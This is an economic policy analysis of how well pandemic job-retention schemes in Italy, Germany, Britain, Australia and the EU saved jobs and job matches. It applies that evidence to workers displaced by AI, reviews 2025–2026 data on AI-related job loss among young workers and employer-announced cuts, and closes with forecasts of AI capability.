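Giupponi and Landais (2023) studied an Italian scheme for firms in prolonged trouble, using the fact that its rules varied with firm size and industry. They found that short-time work cut hours and preserved jobs while firms received the money. But according to the European Commission's summary of the study, the gains in employment and wages did not last after the support ended.

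The Italian result is the most relevant to permanent job loss because it shows how a low cost per job saved can mislead. Suppose an insurer is about to dismiss 100 clerks whose work it has given to AI, and the state pays it to keep them for a year. The windfall share is zero because all 100 jobs would otherwise have gone, so the scheme looks perfectly targeted when measured during that year. If the insurer dismisses all 100 clerks when the money stops, the state has paid for 100 job-years but saved no jobs beyond that year.

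### Germany and the European Union

The pandemic evidence for Germany is rougher. HM Treasury and HMRC cite an International Monetary Fund comparison of German states that concluded unemployment would have peaked two to three percentage points higher without Kurzarbeit. In a labour force of about 45 million, that is roughly 0.9 million to 1.35 million people. The 22.1 billion euros spent in 2020 therefore works out to about 16,000 to 25,000 euros per job. States differ in their industries as well as in their use of Kurzarbeit, so these figures are accurate to an order of magnitude at best.

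The European Commission reports an estimate that job-retention schemes saved between 1.03 million and 1.66 million jobs in 2020 in the countries that borrowed from the EU to pay for them. The borrowing covered about 31.5 million people that year. This implies one job saved for every 19 to 31 people covered, compared with one for every five in Australia and about one for every three in Britain.

The Commission calls this estimate conservative and also reports a far larger one, in which the schemes saved the equivalent of 13.3% of all EU employment in 2020. With about 200 million people in work, that would be more than 25 million jobs. It is hard to believe that employers would have dismissed so many people in a shutdown that most of them expected to be short. The lower estimate looks too cautious beside the British and Australian evidence, but the gap between the two is mainly a reason not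 to rely on any single total.

### Why the estimates differ

Some of the variation reflects real differences in the size of the shock, since a subsidy can save many jobs only if many are in danger. Hochmuth's *Tackling unemployment in recession* found, using German data, that expanding short-time work reduced unemployment in recessions but tended to raise it in expansions. AI could remove jobs while the economy is growing, when this evidence suggests that expanding short-time work is less likely to help.

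Targeting matters because the firms in most trouble have the strongest reason to join a scheme, so wider coverage reaches more jobs that were already safe. Hertweck's *Extension of short-time work schemes during the Great Recession* compared rich countries in 2008–09 and found that short-time work did less to hold down unemployment as take-up rose. The Paycheck Protection Program is an extreme case of wide coverage, since it reached almost every small firm.

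*Does Short-Time Work Save Jobs?* (Balleer, Gehrke and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes two ways that use of short-time work can grow. Under fixed rules, more firms qualify automatically when business is bad, and the paper found that this saved jobs cheaply in Germany. Government decisions to loosen the rules had no effect. This is evidence for having a scheme ready before a crisis, but weaker evidence against the emergency measures of 2020, because Britain and Australia had no standing scheme that could expand automatically.

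A subsidy should also save fewer jobs where firms can negotiate temporary pay cuts, as in Germany, than where contracts or minimum wages prevent them.

Finally, the cost per job depends on whether a scheme pays only for hours lost. In late May 2020, only about 400,000 of the 3.5 million people on JobKeeper were stood down. Most of the others were working, and their employers still received the full subsidy. Kurzarbeit and furlough paid only for lost hours, so a busy firm would have had to turn away customers to get the subsidy.

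AI would weaken that deterrent. An insurer whose software settles most claims could send half its clerks home without losing customers. It could then collect short-time pay for them even if it had always intended to keep and retrain them at its own expense.

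## Data on job moves, matching and productivity after the schemes

An estimate of jobs saved gives the same weight to a receptionist who returns to a busy hotel and one who spends another year on the payroll of a failing hotel. In the second case, the subsidy may have delayed a move to a better job. Researchers can't directly measure how well a worker suits a job, so they look at how long people stay, where they go when they leave and what they earn afterwards. They also check whether workers move from less productive to more productive firms.

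### Returning to work in Europe and the United States

The main expected benefit of the schemes was that employers could restart quickly, without the delay and cost of rehiring. HM Treasury and HMRC describe this as furlough's main economic benefit, and their research suggests that support until September 2021 helped employers reopen quickly.

American employers laid off far more people than European ones. US unemployment rose from 3.5% in February 2020 to almost 15% in April, according to official figures, when about 18 million people were on temporary layoff, meaning they expected their old employer to recall them. In the EU the rate rose only from about 6.5% to just under 8%. But by December only about 3 million Americans were still on temporary layoff, and the number who had lost their jobs for good had risen by only about 2 million since February. Some of the others laid off in the spring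 had stopped looking for work, but most were working again, many for their old employer. By the spring of 2022 unemployment was below 4% in the United States and close to 6% in the EU, close to or below the pre-pandemic rates.

A job match can therefore survive a layoff if the employer still wants the worker back. Europe's schemes spared millions of people unemployment in 2020, but the evidence that they left Europe with better matches two years later is much weaker. In *The Coronavirus Job Retention Scheme* (2021), a report for the British think tank Institute for Government, Pope and Shearer argued that furlough helped Britain's labour market recover faster in 2021 than America's. They were writing while the American recovery was still under way. The comparison also can't isolate the effect of furlough, because the two countries had different lockdowns and levels of public spending, and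 the United States had its own retention scheme, the Paycheck Protection Program.

### After furlough ended in Britain

British employers were struggling to fill posts by the summer of 2021, with a record 1,034,000 vacancies between June and August, while furlough still supported more than 1.5 million jobs. The Institute for Government warned that the scheme could be slowing the movement of workers from failing businesses to thriving ones. The Institute for Fiscal Studies listed furlough among the causes of the vacancies, along with a fall in the number of EU workers and jobs that had become less attractive. It added that many vacancies were in different regions and industries from the people at risk of unemployment, so ending furlough could not have filled them all.

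More than a million people were still on furlough when the scheme closed that September. The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), Britain's official fiscal forecaster, asked HMRC to trace 894,300 of their jobs. According to the OBR's *What happened to furloughed employees after the CJRS closed* (2022), 19.2% of these workers had left their employer by January 2022, compared with 7.6% of workers who had not been on furlough in September. The gap of 11.6 percentage points amounts to about 104,000 jobs. But 90% of the furloughed group were on a payroll in January, most with the same employer.

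Some of the leavers would probably have changed jobs earlier without furlough. To allow for this, the OBR started the comparison in May 2021 instead of September. Over the summer, workers not on furlough had changed jobs at the usual rate, while the furloughed group had hardly moved. Including those months reduced the gap to 2.6 percentage points, or about 23,000 jobs.

That adjustment may be too generous to furlough. HMRC's furloughed group included only people who had also received furlough pay in the spring, so it left out those who had moved to another job over the summer. The group would have shown almost no summer moves even if furlough had not delayed any. The OBR also did not match the two groups by pay, industry or age, and low-paid staff in small firms change jobs often anyway. It is safer to treat 2.6 and 11.6 points as the ends of a range.

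Low-paid workers were by far the most likely to leave. Their excess departure rate by January, before the adjustment for delayed moves, was more than 11 times that of the highest-paid group. The OBR suggests that keeping low-hours workers on furlough cost employers so little that they did it even when the job had poor prospects. If so, making employers pay part of the cost is a weak test of which jobs they expect to return when their share is only a few pounds a week.

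HM Treasury and HMRC conclude that furlough did not restrict job moves enough to harm productivity substantially. They also find that furloughed employees were no more likely than others to leave the labour force. The scheme's closure had little effect on unemployment, which supports these findings, but vacancies were at a record high at the time. If the scheme had closed in a slump, the same workers might have had no jobs to move to.

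### German firms that reached the time limit

Germany has better data on what happens when support ends, because its records cover every establishment on short-time work (Kurzarbeit) since 2009 and link to workers' later jobs. Brinkmann and colleagues used these records to compare establishments that claimed Kurzarbeit for the maximum duration with others that stopped earlier, looking at claims between 2009 and 2018.

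Employment in both groups fell by about 0.5% a month while they were on the scheme. Afterwards, it gradually stabilised in the establishments that had stopped early but began to fall faster in those that had reached the limit. The establishments that had reached the limit hired at about the same rate as before, but more of their staff left.

Nearly all the additional leavers went straight to another employer. A worker's chance of becoming unemployed rose by less than 0.4 percentage points when support ran out, and it hardly changed even in the third of local labour markets with the highest unemployment.

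This pattern suggests that Kurzarbeit had been delaying moves more than preventing unemployment. It isn't proof, because establishments that need support until the last permitted month are usually in worse trouble than those that stop early. A move to another employer also doesn't show that the new job was better. But the workers knew that support would end and could look for other work while they still had a job, and most of those who left seem to have found it.

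### The 2012 extension

A policy change in 2012 allowed Brinkmann and colleagues to make a fairer comparison. At the start of that year, the maximum duration for new claims returned to six months. On 25 November the labour minister, Ursula von der Leyen, publicly rejected any change, but on 7 December she doubled the limit to 12 months because the European debt crisis appeared to be reaching German industry.

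The extension applied to firms already on the scheme. A firm that started in May had used up its six months by the end of October and got nothing more. A firm that started in July was in its sixth month when the minister announced the extension, and could stay on the scheme until the following June. Firms could not have planned for this, so the month they started determined, almost by chance, which of several otherwise similar firms got more support.

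The researchers compared firms that started before and after June 2012. They left out firms that started that month because the monthly records don't show which of them qualified. They allowed for trends across starting months, and used firms that started in 2011 to remove seasonal differences. The sample contained about 7,000 firms with 665,000 workers. Firms on either side of the cut-off were similar in size and pay, and a similar share were in manufacturing.

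| Outcome for workers at firms eligible for 12 months instead of 6 | Difference in percentage points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Still at the same firm after one year | +2.8 | 3.1 |
| Employed anywhere after one year | +0.3 | 1.4 |
| Wage growth after two years | +2.5 | 1.3 |
| Wage growth after three years | +4.7 | 1.6 |
| Wage growth after four years | +5.9 | 1.8 |

The extension had no detectable effect on whether people had a job. The share out of work after a year was 0.3 percentage points lower, well within the margin of error. (The standard error is 1 point in the paper's introduction and 1.4 in its detailed results.) If the extension did anything, it kept a few workers at their old firm who would otherwise have worked at another.

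Brinkmann and colleagues call this a precisely estimated zero, which slightly overstates the precision. With the larger standard error, the 95% range for the effect on the share of people out of work runs from a fall of about 3 percentage points to a rise of 2.4. The average firm in the study had 67 employees, so the result is compatible with two jobs saved per firm. Some eligible firms stopped claiming before they reached the extra months, which would dilute any effect. The result does rule out the possibility that large numbers of workers would have become unemployed without the extension.

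The 5.9-point difference in wages is surprisingly large. Average pay at firms that started in 2012 rose by about 11% over the next four years, so the difference is more than half of the normal increase. The researchers' model predicts the direction of the effect, because firms in the model ask for wage concessions when their support runs out. Other results fit this explanation. The wage difference was larger where local unemployment was high, which weakens workers' bargaining position, and smaller at firms with plenty of cash. Groups of firms where wages adjusted more also lost fewer jobs.

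The timing fits less well, because the extra support had run out by the end of 2013 but the wage difference more than doubled between the second year and the fourth. In the researchers' model, the difference should disappear once firms recover. A worker who gave up a pay rise in 2013 could earn less for years afterwards, but that alone would keep the difference steady rather than widen it.

The larger limitation is that the crisis the government feared never reached the German labour market. Unemployment stayed low, and workers could find other jobs. In the model, longer support does save jobs when the shock is very large, possibly as large as the pandemic. The researchers found no sign that longer support saved more jobs in areas of high unemployment, which is some reassurance, but those areas were part of a healthy national economy, so the finding may not hold in a national slump.

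The main sample also left out firms with five or fewer full-time employees and those without published accounts. The smaller firms it missed were more likely to show gains in employment and less likely to show gains in wages. This matters because the pandemic schemes reached far more small firms than earlier schemes had. The reform also allowed a comparison only between 12 months of support and six, which gives little evidence on whether six months was better than none.

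Brinkmann and colleagues had data on individual workers for 2020 and 2021. They used pre-pandemic patterns to predict how likely each worker was to stay with an employer for a year. Firms were slightly more likely to use Kurzarbeit for workers with a low predicted chance of staying. Workers on the scheme then stayed more often than similar colleagues who were not on it, and were less often working for another employer. The researchers could not compare otherwise identical workers in these data, but the pattern matches the one from 2012.

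If the German result carried over to an insurer that had automated its claims handling, a longer limit would mostly delay the clerks' departure. That would do little harm as long as other employers wanted them. The German workers who left could often do similar work elsewhere, but claims clerks might not be able to if every other insurer had bought the same software.

### When JobKeeper began to hold workers back

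A scheme can also affect productivity by changing which firms grow. Normally, more productive firms take on staff and less productive ones shrink, which raises the economy's output. Andrews, Bahar and Hambur (2023), in *The Effects of COVID-19 and JobKeeper on Productivity-Enhancing Reallocation in Australia*, tested whether this continued during the pandemic. They combined payroll records with tax data from 2018–19, which showed how productive each firm was before the pandemic.

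Between March 2020 and May 2021, employment growth was 11.1 percentage points higher in highly productive firms than in unproductive ones, defined as firms one standard deviation above and below their industry's average productivity. The link between productivity and employment growth therefore persisted during the pandemic, but annual data show that in the financial year 2020–21 it was only about a quarter as strong as in the eight years before the pandemic.

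To test whether JobKeeper was responsible, the researchers compared industries within each state by how many workers were on the scheme or had just come off it.

| Period | Industries compared | How much faster productive firms grew, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| March to August 2020 | 60% of workers on JobKeeper | 7.2 |
| | 15% on JobKeeper | 4.1 |
| September to November 2020 | 38% of workers came off JobKeeper | 2.9 |
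| | 7% came off | 0.5 |
| March to May 2021 | 17% of workers came off JobKeeper | 6.6 |
| | 1.5% came off | 5.0 |

In the first six months, productive firms did better where JobKeeper was common. The scheme seems to have protected productive firms that were short of cash. In a summary for Austaxpolicy, an Australian tax policy blog, the researchers suggest that these firms were more willing to bear the cost of staying open because they had more to gain from surviving.

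By September 2020 much of the economy had recovered. Firms had qualified for the first six months of JobKeeper with a single forecast of their revenue, but now they had to show that it had actually fallen. Many strong firms left the scheme. Those that remained included businesses still under restrictions, but also some that had failed to adapt or had been declining before the pandemic. Workers began to move to more productive firms where many had come off JobKeeper, but hardly at all where few had.

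These industries differed in other ways, and the ones that left JobKeeper fastest were also recovering fastest. Andrews and colleagues allowed for changes in each industry's total employment and repeated the analysis on data from a year later to check for seasonal patterns. The pattern from September to November 2020 did not recur in the same months of 2021, but a pattern similar to that of March to May 2021 appeared in 2022, a year after JobKeeper had closed. The evidence that the scheme was holding back reallocation is therefore fairly good for September 2020 and doubtful for its final months.

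The researchers estimate that labour productivity would have been 1.5% lower by November 2020 if the government had not begun phasing out JobKeeper. They also estimate that JobKeeper's first phase raised productivity by 2.6%, but only compared with an extreme case in which the pandemic completely broke the link between a firm's productivity and its growth. Neither figure is a measured effect on national output. Together they are a reason to start with a broad scheme and tighten its rules early, as Australia did.

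Lee, Nolan and Wong (2025), in *Did JobSaver maintain valuable worker-firm matches?*, followed workers instead of firms. JobSaver, a New South Wales scheme during the 2021 lockdowns, paid firms 40% of their payroll as long as they kept the same number of staff. An employer could therefore replace a worker who left and still receive the full payment, whereas JobKeeper had paid for particular workers.

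People covered by both schemes were 3 to 4 percentage points more likely than unsupported workers to be in the same job two years later. They earned about 3,000 Australian dollars less in the 2021–22 financial year and 1,800 less in 2023–24. People covered only by JobSaver were more likely than unsupported workers to leave their jobs, and earned about the same. Lee and colleagues conclude that long support may have kept workers in unsuitable jobs, and that JobSaver's flexibility limited the damage.

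The researchers adjusted for differences between workers and firms, but a business that needed both schemes had suffered two severe falls in revenue and might have paid less anyway. The first earnings figure also covers the lockdown months, so part of it may reflect lost hours. The gap two years later is harder to dismiss. However, the researchers treat leaving early as a sign of a weak match and staying on low pay as a sign of being stuck, so almost any pattern of job moves could count against a retention scheme.

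### Mismatch between occupations

A worker whose occupation is shrinking needs to change occupation as well as employer. *Occupational reallocation and mismatch in the wake of the Covid‑19 pandemic* (2024), by researchers from the OECD, the job site Indeed and George Washington University, is the main attempt to measure whether retention schemes slowed such moves. It compares job postings with jobseekers' clicks on Indeed across 55 occupations in 19 countries.

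Mismatch is measured as half the sum of the absolute differences between each occupation's share of postings and its share of clicks. For example, if services account for 10% of postings and 30% of clicks, and manufacturing accounts for the rest, each occupation's shares differ by 20 percentage points and mismatch is 20%. A score of zero would mean that jobseekers' interest was spread across occupations in the same proportions as vacancies, though there could still be too few vacancies for everyone.

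Indeed's research arm, Hiring Lab (2024), found that mismatch rose from an average of about 26% before the pandemic to almost 30%. In three months, 6% of postings moved from one occupation to another, a shift that would have taken more than three years at the earlier pace. Mismatch was back to normal by the middle or end of 2022, but the mix of jobs still differed from 2019, with sales and customer service, for example, making up a smaller share of postings.

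Mismatch fell substantially more slowly in countries with short-time work, while wage subsidies had no discernible effect. Indeed's Hiring Lab explains that workers on reduced hours put off looking for a new job, whereas firms on a wage subsidy could let some staff go and still receive the subsidy for the rest.

The grouping of countries makes this explanation hard to accept. Fourteen of the 19 count as having short-time work, which leaves only five for comparison. The 14 include Britain, whose scheme began as furlough, and the United States, where work-sharing was tiny and mass layoffs were the main response. Employers keeping staff on reduced hours can hardly explain a slower adjustment in the United States. Countries with short-time work may also have had longer restrictions or different industries. Finally, clicks indicate interest in a job but don't show whether the person took it or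 could do it.

The OECD's earlier *The cost of hours not worked for the government, firms and workers* also points the other way. It found that employers filled vacancies more slowly during the pandemic than past data would predict, but the shortfall was unrelated to countries' use of retention schemes. Both findings could be true. Employers in countries that used the schemes more might have filled posts as quickly as employers elsewhere by hiring students or people already working in the same field, while workers on short-time work stayed in their jobs.

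### Productivity across the EU

The European Commission found that countries whose schemes covered a broad range of firms had lower labour productivity on average two and three years later. This agrees with the Australian evidence, but it is the weakest causal evidence of these results. The Commission describes the figures as correlations, they cover at most 27 countries, and an energy crisis in the meantime hit some of those countries far harder than others.

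A scheme can also lower average productivity while raising total output. Suppose 90 workers each produce goods worth 100 euros an hour. A scheme keeps ten more people in work who would otherwise have been unemployed, and each produces 60 euros' worth an hour. Total output rises from 9,000 euros an hour to 9,600, but output per worker falls from 100 euros to 96. The scheme would have harmed the economy only if those ten people could have found more productive work elsewhere, and national averages can't show whether they could.

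### Why the findings disagree

Workers at German firms with longer support earned more afterwards, but Australians with the longest support earned less. The German comparison is better evidence of the effect of longer support, because the German firms differed mainly in the month they had applied, while the Australian firms differed in how badly the pandemic had hurt them. However, the German comparison covers only an extra six months of support in a mild downturn, and some Australians were on support for much longer.

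The evidence on wage subsidies conflicts too. JobKeeper seems to have slowed workers' moves to more productive firms, while another study found that wage subsidies had no visible effect on occupational mismatch. The two studies measured different kinds of movement. If a waiter leaves a struggling café for a thriving one, productivity rises but the occupational mix stays the same. Andrews and colleagues would have detected that move, which a measure based on occupations would miss.

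The best evidence, from Germany in 2012 and Australia in September 2020, is about workers moving between employers, often to do much the same job. It suggests that long support delays these moves and that most people make them quickly once support ends. But a claims clerk whose occupation is disappearing because of AI has to move into different work, which is harder, and the only pandemic evidence on that kind of move is the comparison of clicks and postings.

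## Data on job loss from AI so far

American insurers announced 5,711 job cuts in November 2026, the most in any month on record. The second-highest total was 5,459, in November 2008, during the financial crisis. These figures come from a monthly count of announced layoffs by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas (Blumenfeld 2026, *Challenger Report*). Some of the insurers cited AI as a reason, so the earlier examples of claims clerks are becoming less hypothetical.

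Few other American statistics look like a crisis. Unemployment fell to 4% in November, although employers cut 6,000 jobs that month when forecasters had expected them to add 90,000, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). The strongest signs of harm from AI are among people at the start of their careers, and researchers disagree about how much of it AI has caused.

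### Young workers in exposed occupations

The most cited evidence comes from the payroll company ADP, whose records Autor and colleagues also used to study the Paycheck Protection Program. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, followed 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, meaning how far a large language model could speed up or take over their tasks. Software development and customer service are highly exposed, while construction is not.

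Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young workers they had at the start, the exposed occupations had 89 at the end and the others had 110. The study's headline figure of 19% is how far 89 falls below 110. Nearly half of that gap comes from growth in the other occupations, so the figure doesn't mean that a fifth of young people in exposed jobs lost them.

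The gap was 15% in data to July 2025 and has widened steadily. Older workers show no comparable gap. Employment in the sample rose 6% over the period, and 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations, so there is no sign of general displacement.

Employers seem to have reduced young workers' employment by hiring fewer of them. Since 2022, the likelihood of leaving a job has fallen at least as much for young people in the occupations most exposed to AI as for those in the least exposed. An employer that stops recruiting graduates soon has fewer staff under 26 without dismissing anyone, because some leave and others turn 26.

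Young workers' employment fell mainly in occupations where people used Anthropic's AI model Claude to do tasks for them, and held steady or rose where people mostly used it to help with their own work. This is the study's best evidence that AI is involved, since a general slump in office work would not obviously affect the two groups of occupations differently. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their findings as early indicators rather than estimates of what AI has caused.

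### Other explanations for the gap

Interest rates are the main alternative to AI as an explanation. Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026) points out that the job market for young people began to worsen before ChatGPT was widely available, as the Federal Reserve was raising rates sharply. A Brookings research review describes a study by Iscenko and Millet, which found that vacancies in occupations exposed to AI also started to fall in 2022, before ChatGPT's release.

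Brynjolfsson and colleagues respond that the gap has kept growing long after interest rates peaked. Adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to those rates also barely changed their estimate. But the sensitivity measure predates 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss the effect of higher rates on office work.

The pandemic complicates the comparison because exposed occupations did unusually well in 2020, when office staff could work from home. Some of the later decline was therefore a return to normal. By mid-2020, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations had risen by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. It has since fallen by about 30 points, to 17 points below its 2018–19 level, and a return to normal can't explain that remaining gap.

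Adjusting for education makes a larger difference. Since late 2022, young workers' employment has fallen by 18 percentage points in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed. Accounting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves this to 9 points. In a second sample, the adjusted fall is 6 points, which is not statistically significant. It is hard to know whether to prefer the adjusted figures. Exposed jobs usually require degrees, so the adjustment removes the effect of anything else that has hurt recent graduates, such as disrupted schooling. But if AI is best at the kind of knowledge universities teach, the adjustment also removes part of AI's own effect.

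The disagreement between data sources is more troubling. Between 2022 and 2024, the same gap was 13.2 points in ADP's records but only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large official survey, where the margin of error includes zero. ADP's clients are larger than average, and the sample includes few very small firms and no new ones. The 19% may therefore be accurate for those firms but too high for the country.

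Young workers in exposed industries also fell behind after two earlier recessions, before generative AI was in use. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Meng and Chen, 2026) uses official data to compare the employment of young and older workers, both in exposed industries and in other industries. By the end of 2025, young workers in exposed industries had fallen behind by about 16% on this measure, compared with 15% after the 2001 recession and 18% after the 2008–09 recession. In both earlier cases, however, older workers in exposed industries lost jobs too, whereas this time their employment appears to have held up. Meng and Chen conclude that they can't attribute the recent decline to AI.

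Weak hiring seems to explain much of young people's difficulty in the job market, and AI has probably added to it. The St. Louis Fed's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* (2026) attributes the largest share of the deterioration between April 2023 and December 2025 to a general fall in job openings. It attributes a smaller but meaningful share to changes in labor demand related to AI, particularly among new graduates.

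### Studies that find no overall effect

Most studies of the whole workforce find little job loss from AI. An October 2026 analysis by the Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no jump in graduate unemployment in the summer of 2026, even after counting people who wanted a job but had stopped looking.

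Unemployment claims would be the first official record of mass layoffs. In the *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)*, Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026) found no surge in claims across California from occupations exposed to AI. The three-month average in September 2026 was about 49,900 new claims, down from 52,200 a month earlier. But claims have risen and stayed high among graduates in exposed occupations, and among exposed workers in the San Francisco Bay Area and in technology industries. The tracker misses people who have never had a job, because they usually can't claim.

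Studies of how people move in and out of work agree that layoffs are not the main problem, but they disagree about who is affected. The Dallas Fed found in January 2026 that fewer young people were moving straight into exposed occupations from outside the workforce, as students do when they graduate. *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026) found that unemployment has risen more in exposed occupations because unemployed people are taking longer to find work. Borovičková and Macaluso, at the Richmond Fed, found that this delay mostly affects people with strong ties to the labour market, especially in exposed occupations, whereas in an ordinary recession it mostly affects people with weaker ties.

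The longer searches matter for retention schemes because, under the break-even rule, keeping a worker idle costs less when other employers aren't hiring. But a slow job market doesn't make the old work more likely to return.

### How much job loss the null results allow

A study can find no effect because there isn't one or because its data are too imprecise to detect one. *How Much Labour Displacement* (Meng and Chen, 2026) calculates how large an effect could have gone undetected.

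In surveys, American workers reported using generative AI for 4.1% to 6.3% of their working hours between late 2024 and mid-2026, and said it saved them time equal to 1.4% to 2.2% of their hours. That is roughly 0.36 hours saved for every hour spent using AI. If employers turned all the saved time into job cuts, a firm of 1,000 people who spent 5% of their time using AI would need 18 fewer staff (1,000 × 5% × 0.36).

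Meng and Chen then repeated the Budget Lab's employment comparison and converted its margin of error into the same units. The data were compatible with a job loss of up to 0.39 for each unit of time spent with AI. The loss would be 0.36 if employers had already turned every saved hour into lower employment, so the comparison can't rule that out. A second comparison, using another researcher's method, can't rule it out either, because its limit was 0.45 and the corresponding benchmark was 0.35.

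If AI takes up 5% of working hours, a limit of 0.39 corresponds to a loss of about 2% of jobs, or roughly 3 million in the United States. The null results are therefore good evidence against a collapse in employment but weak evidence that AI has eliminated few jobs. The calculation assumes that time spent using AI rises in proportion to an occupation's measured exposure, which nobody has confirmed. Because 0.39 is so close to 0.36, a modest change in the assumptions could reverse the conclusion for the Budget Lab comparison.

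### What employers say about their own cuts

Employers cited AI as the reason for 20,992 of the job cuts they announced in November 2026, or 28% of the total, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Challenger figures. From January through November, they attributed 142,393 cuts to AI, 160% more than in the same period of 2025.

Total announced cuts fell by 41% over the same period, to 692,510. Much of that drop reflects the unusually large government layoffs of 2025, and excluding government, announced cuts fell by a little under a quarter. The cuts attributed to AI come to about 13,000 a month, while American employers have laid off or dismissed around 1.6 million people in a typical month in recent years. Many layoffs are never announced, so the true number due to AI could be much higher.

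A firm's statement that AI caused job cuts is weak evidence that it did. Investors may welcome a company that replaces staff with software and worry about one that is losing customers, so a manager with falling sales has a motive to attribute job cuts to AI, a practice critics call "AI washing". Other firms may avoid mentioning AI because it angers staff and the public. According to Briefly, Amazon cut more than 30,000 jobs between October 2025 and early 2026 during a major push into AI, but said the purpose was to reduce bureaucracy. The phrase "because of AI" is also ambiguous, since a technology company that dismisses staff to pay for data centres can use it truthfully even if no software has taken over their work.

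Announcements are also irregular. November's figure was more than 16 times October's, which reflects when a few large companies published their plans more than how fast software replaced people. Some of the plans cover years. Procter & Gamble, the consumer goods company, said in November that it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. If 6% of those workers retired or left each year and the company didn't replace them, that workforce would shrink by 22% in four years without any dismissals.

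Confidential surveys give managers less reason to impress investors, and they show smaller effects. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten said AI had not affected employment at their firm in the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to cut employment by 0.7% over the next three. In a revised version of the study, more than 40% of firms expected either gains or losses (Orrell, 2026, in *THE DAILY SCRAPE*), so the small average conceals larger expected changes in both directions. *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026) reached a similar conclusion from the New York Fed's regional business surveys.

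More recent reports are less reassuring. *The Fed Just Found AI Is Starting to Cost Jobs* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the Federal Reserve's October 2026 round-up of local business conditions found AI starting to eliminate jobs in five of its 12 districts. The round-up draws on accounts from local contacts, which can show a change before official data do but can't measure its size.

Workers report far more job losses from AI than employers do. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers in the summer of 2026, in which about 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023 and 9% said they had received a promotion related to it. In a workforce of about 170 million, 3% is about 5 million people, more than 20 times the 214,218 job cuts that employers have attributed to AI since 2023. Workers may be wrong about why they lost a job, and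 with a sample this small the true share could easily be 2% or 4%. The size of the gap is a reason not to use either count as the test for public support.

### Firms that cut staff and then needed people again

The best argument for a temporary job-retention scheme is that some employers have replaced people with AI too soon. In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia said it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot, which it said had reduced calls. The workers' union said calls were increasing and the bank was offering overtime to handle them. In August the bank admitted it had misjudged its needs, apologised and let the workers keep their jobs.

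Klarna, a Swedish payments company, took longer to change course. In February 2024 it said an AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the emphasis on cost had lowered quality, and the company began recruiting people again so that customers could always speak to a human.

Short-term support would have suited the Australian case, where the work had never gone away and the mistake came to light within weeks. It would have been a poor fit for Klarna, which took about 15 months to change its mind and then recruited remote staff on flexible hours instead of restoring the old jobs. Much of Klarna's earlier staff reduction had also come from not replacing people who left, and a retention scheme can't keep workers in jobs they have already left.

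IBM's case differs from these reversals, although it often appears in lists of them. Its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, said in 2025 that AI had replaced a couple of hundred human resources staff while the company's total employment had grown, in areas such as programming and sales. A human resources clerk kept on furlough would have been waiting for a job that never came back, even though IBM was hiring.

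Reversals of AI layoffs attract attention, so a list of them can't show how common they are. It also isn't obvious that the public should pay for them. An employer that might need its staff again already has a reason to test the software before letting them go, and a subsidy would weaken that reason by making a mistaken layoff cheaper.

### Comparison with the pandemic

| | Pandemic, spring 2020 | AI, to late 2026 |
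|---|---|---|
| Does the work return? | Most of it did within months | Seldom expected, though some employers have reversed cuts |
| Employers' finances | Many firms had little or no revenue | Firms that use AI more tend to be more productive |
| How jobs are lost | Sudden layoffs, or furlough in their place | Mainly through fewer hires |
| Workers most affected | Staff of shops, restaurants and hotels | Young people in exposed occupations, and some experienced jobseekers |
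| Cause | Plain to everyone | Disputed, even among researchers with payroll data |
| Speed | US unemployment rose by more than 11 percentage points in two months | The gap for young workers widened by 4 percentage points in 11 months |

The most common justification for a retention scheme is that employers are short of cash, which usually isn't true of those saving money with AI. An insurer that cuts its expenses with software can usually afford to keep its clerks for a few more months, but lets them go because it no longer needs them. Firms that lose business to AI are the most likely to run short of cash, such as a translation agency whose clients now use software. The agency's finances might resemble those of a restaurant closed during the pandemic, but it has no reopening to wait for.

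Reduced hiring is a larger obstacle, since a retention scheme can't help people who were never hired. It could even hurt their chances. If the state paid an insurer to keep ten clerks on half hours, the insurer would have spare staff whenever work picked up and less need to recruit a graduate. That was worth accepting in the pandemic to prevent mass layoffs, but it wouldn't be now, while layoffs are still low and young people are struggling to get hired.

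The slower pace, on the other hand, gives governments time. In 2020 they accepted weak checks and broad eligibility because millions of people needed money within weeks. Nothing in the data to late 2026 shows a need to make that compromise again. As long as job losses don't suddenly speed up, a government could take a year to design support for displaced workers, test it on a small scale and set up the records it would need.

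### Expectations for the next few years

Forecasts of that pace differ widely. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, said in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Its forecasters gave between a 35% and 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The researcher Ege Erdil, in a debate published by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel the same month, gave about a 20% chance of a rapid acceleration that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040.

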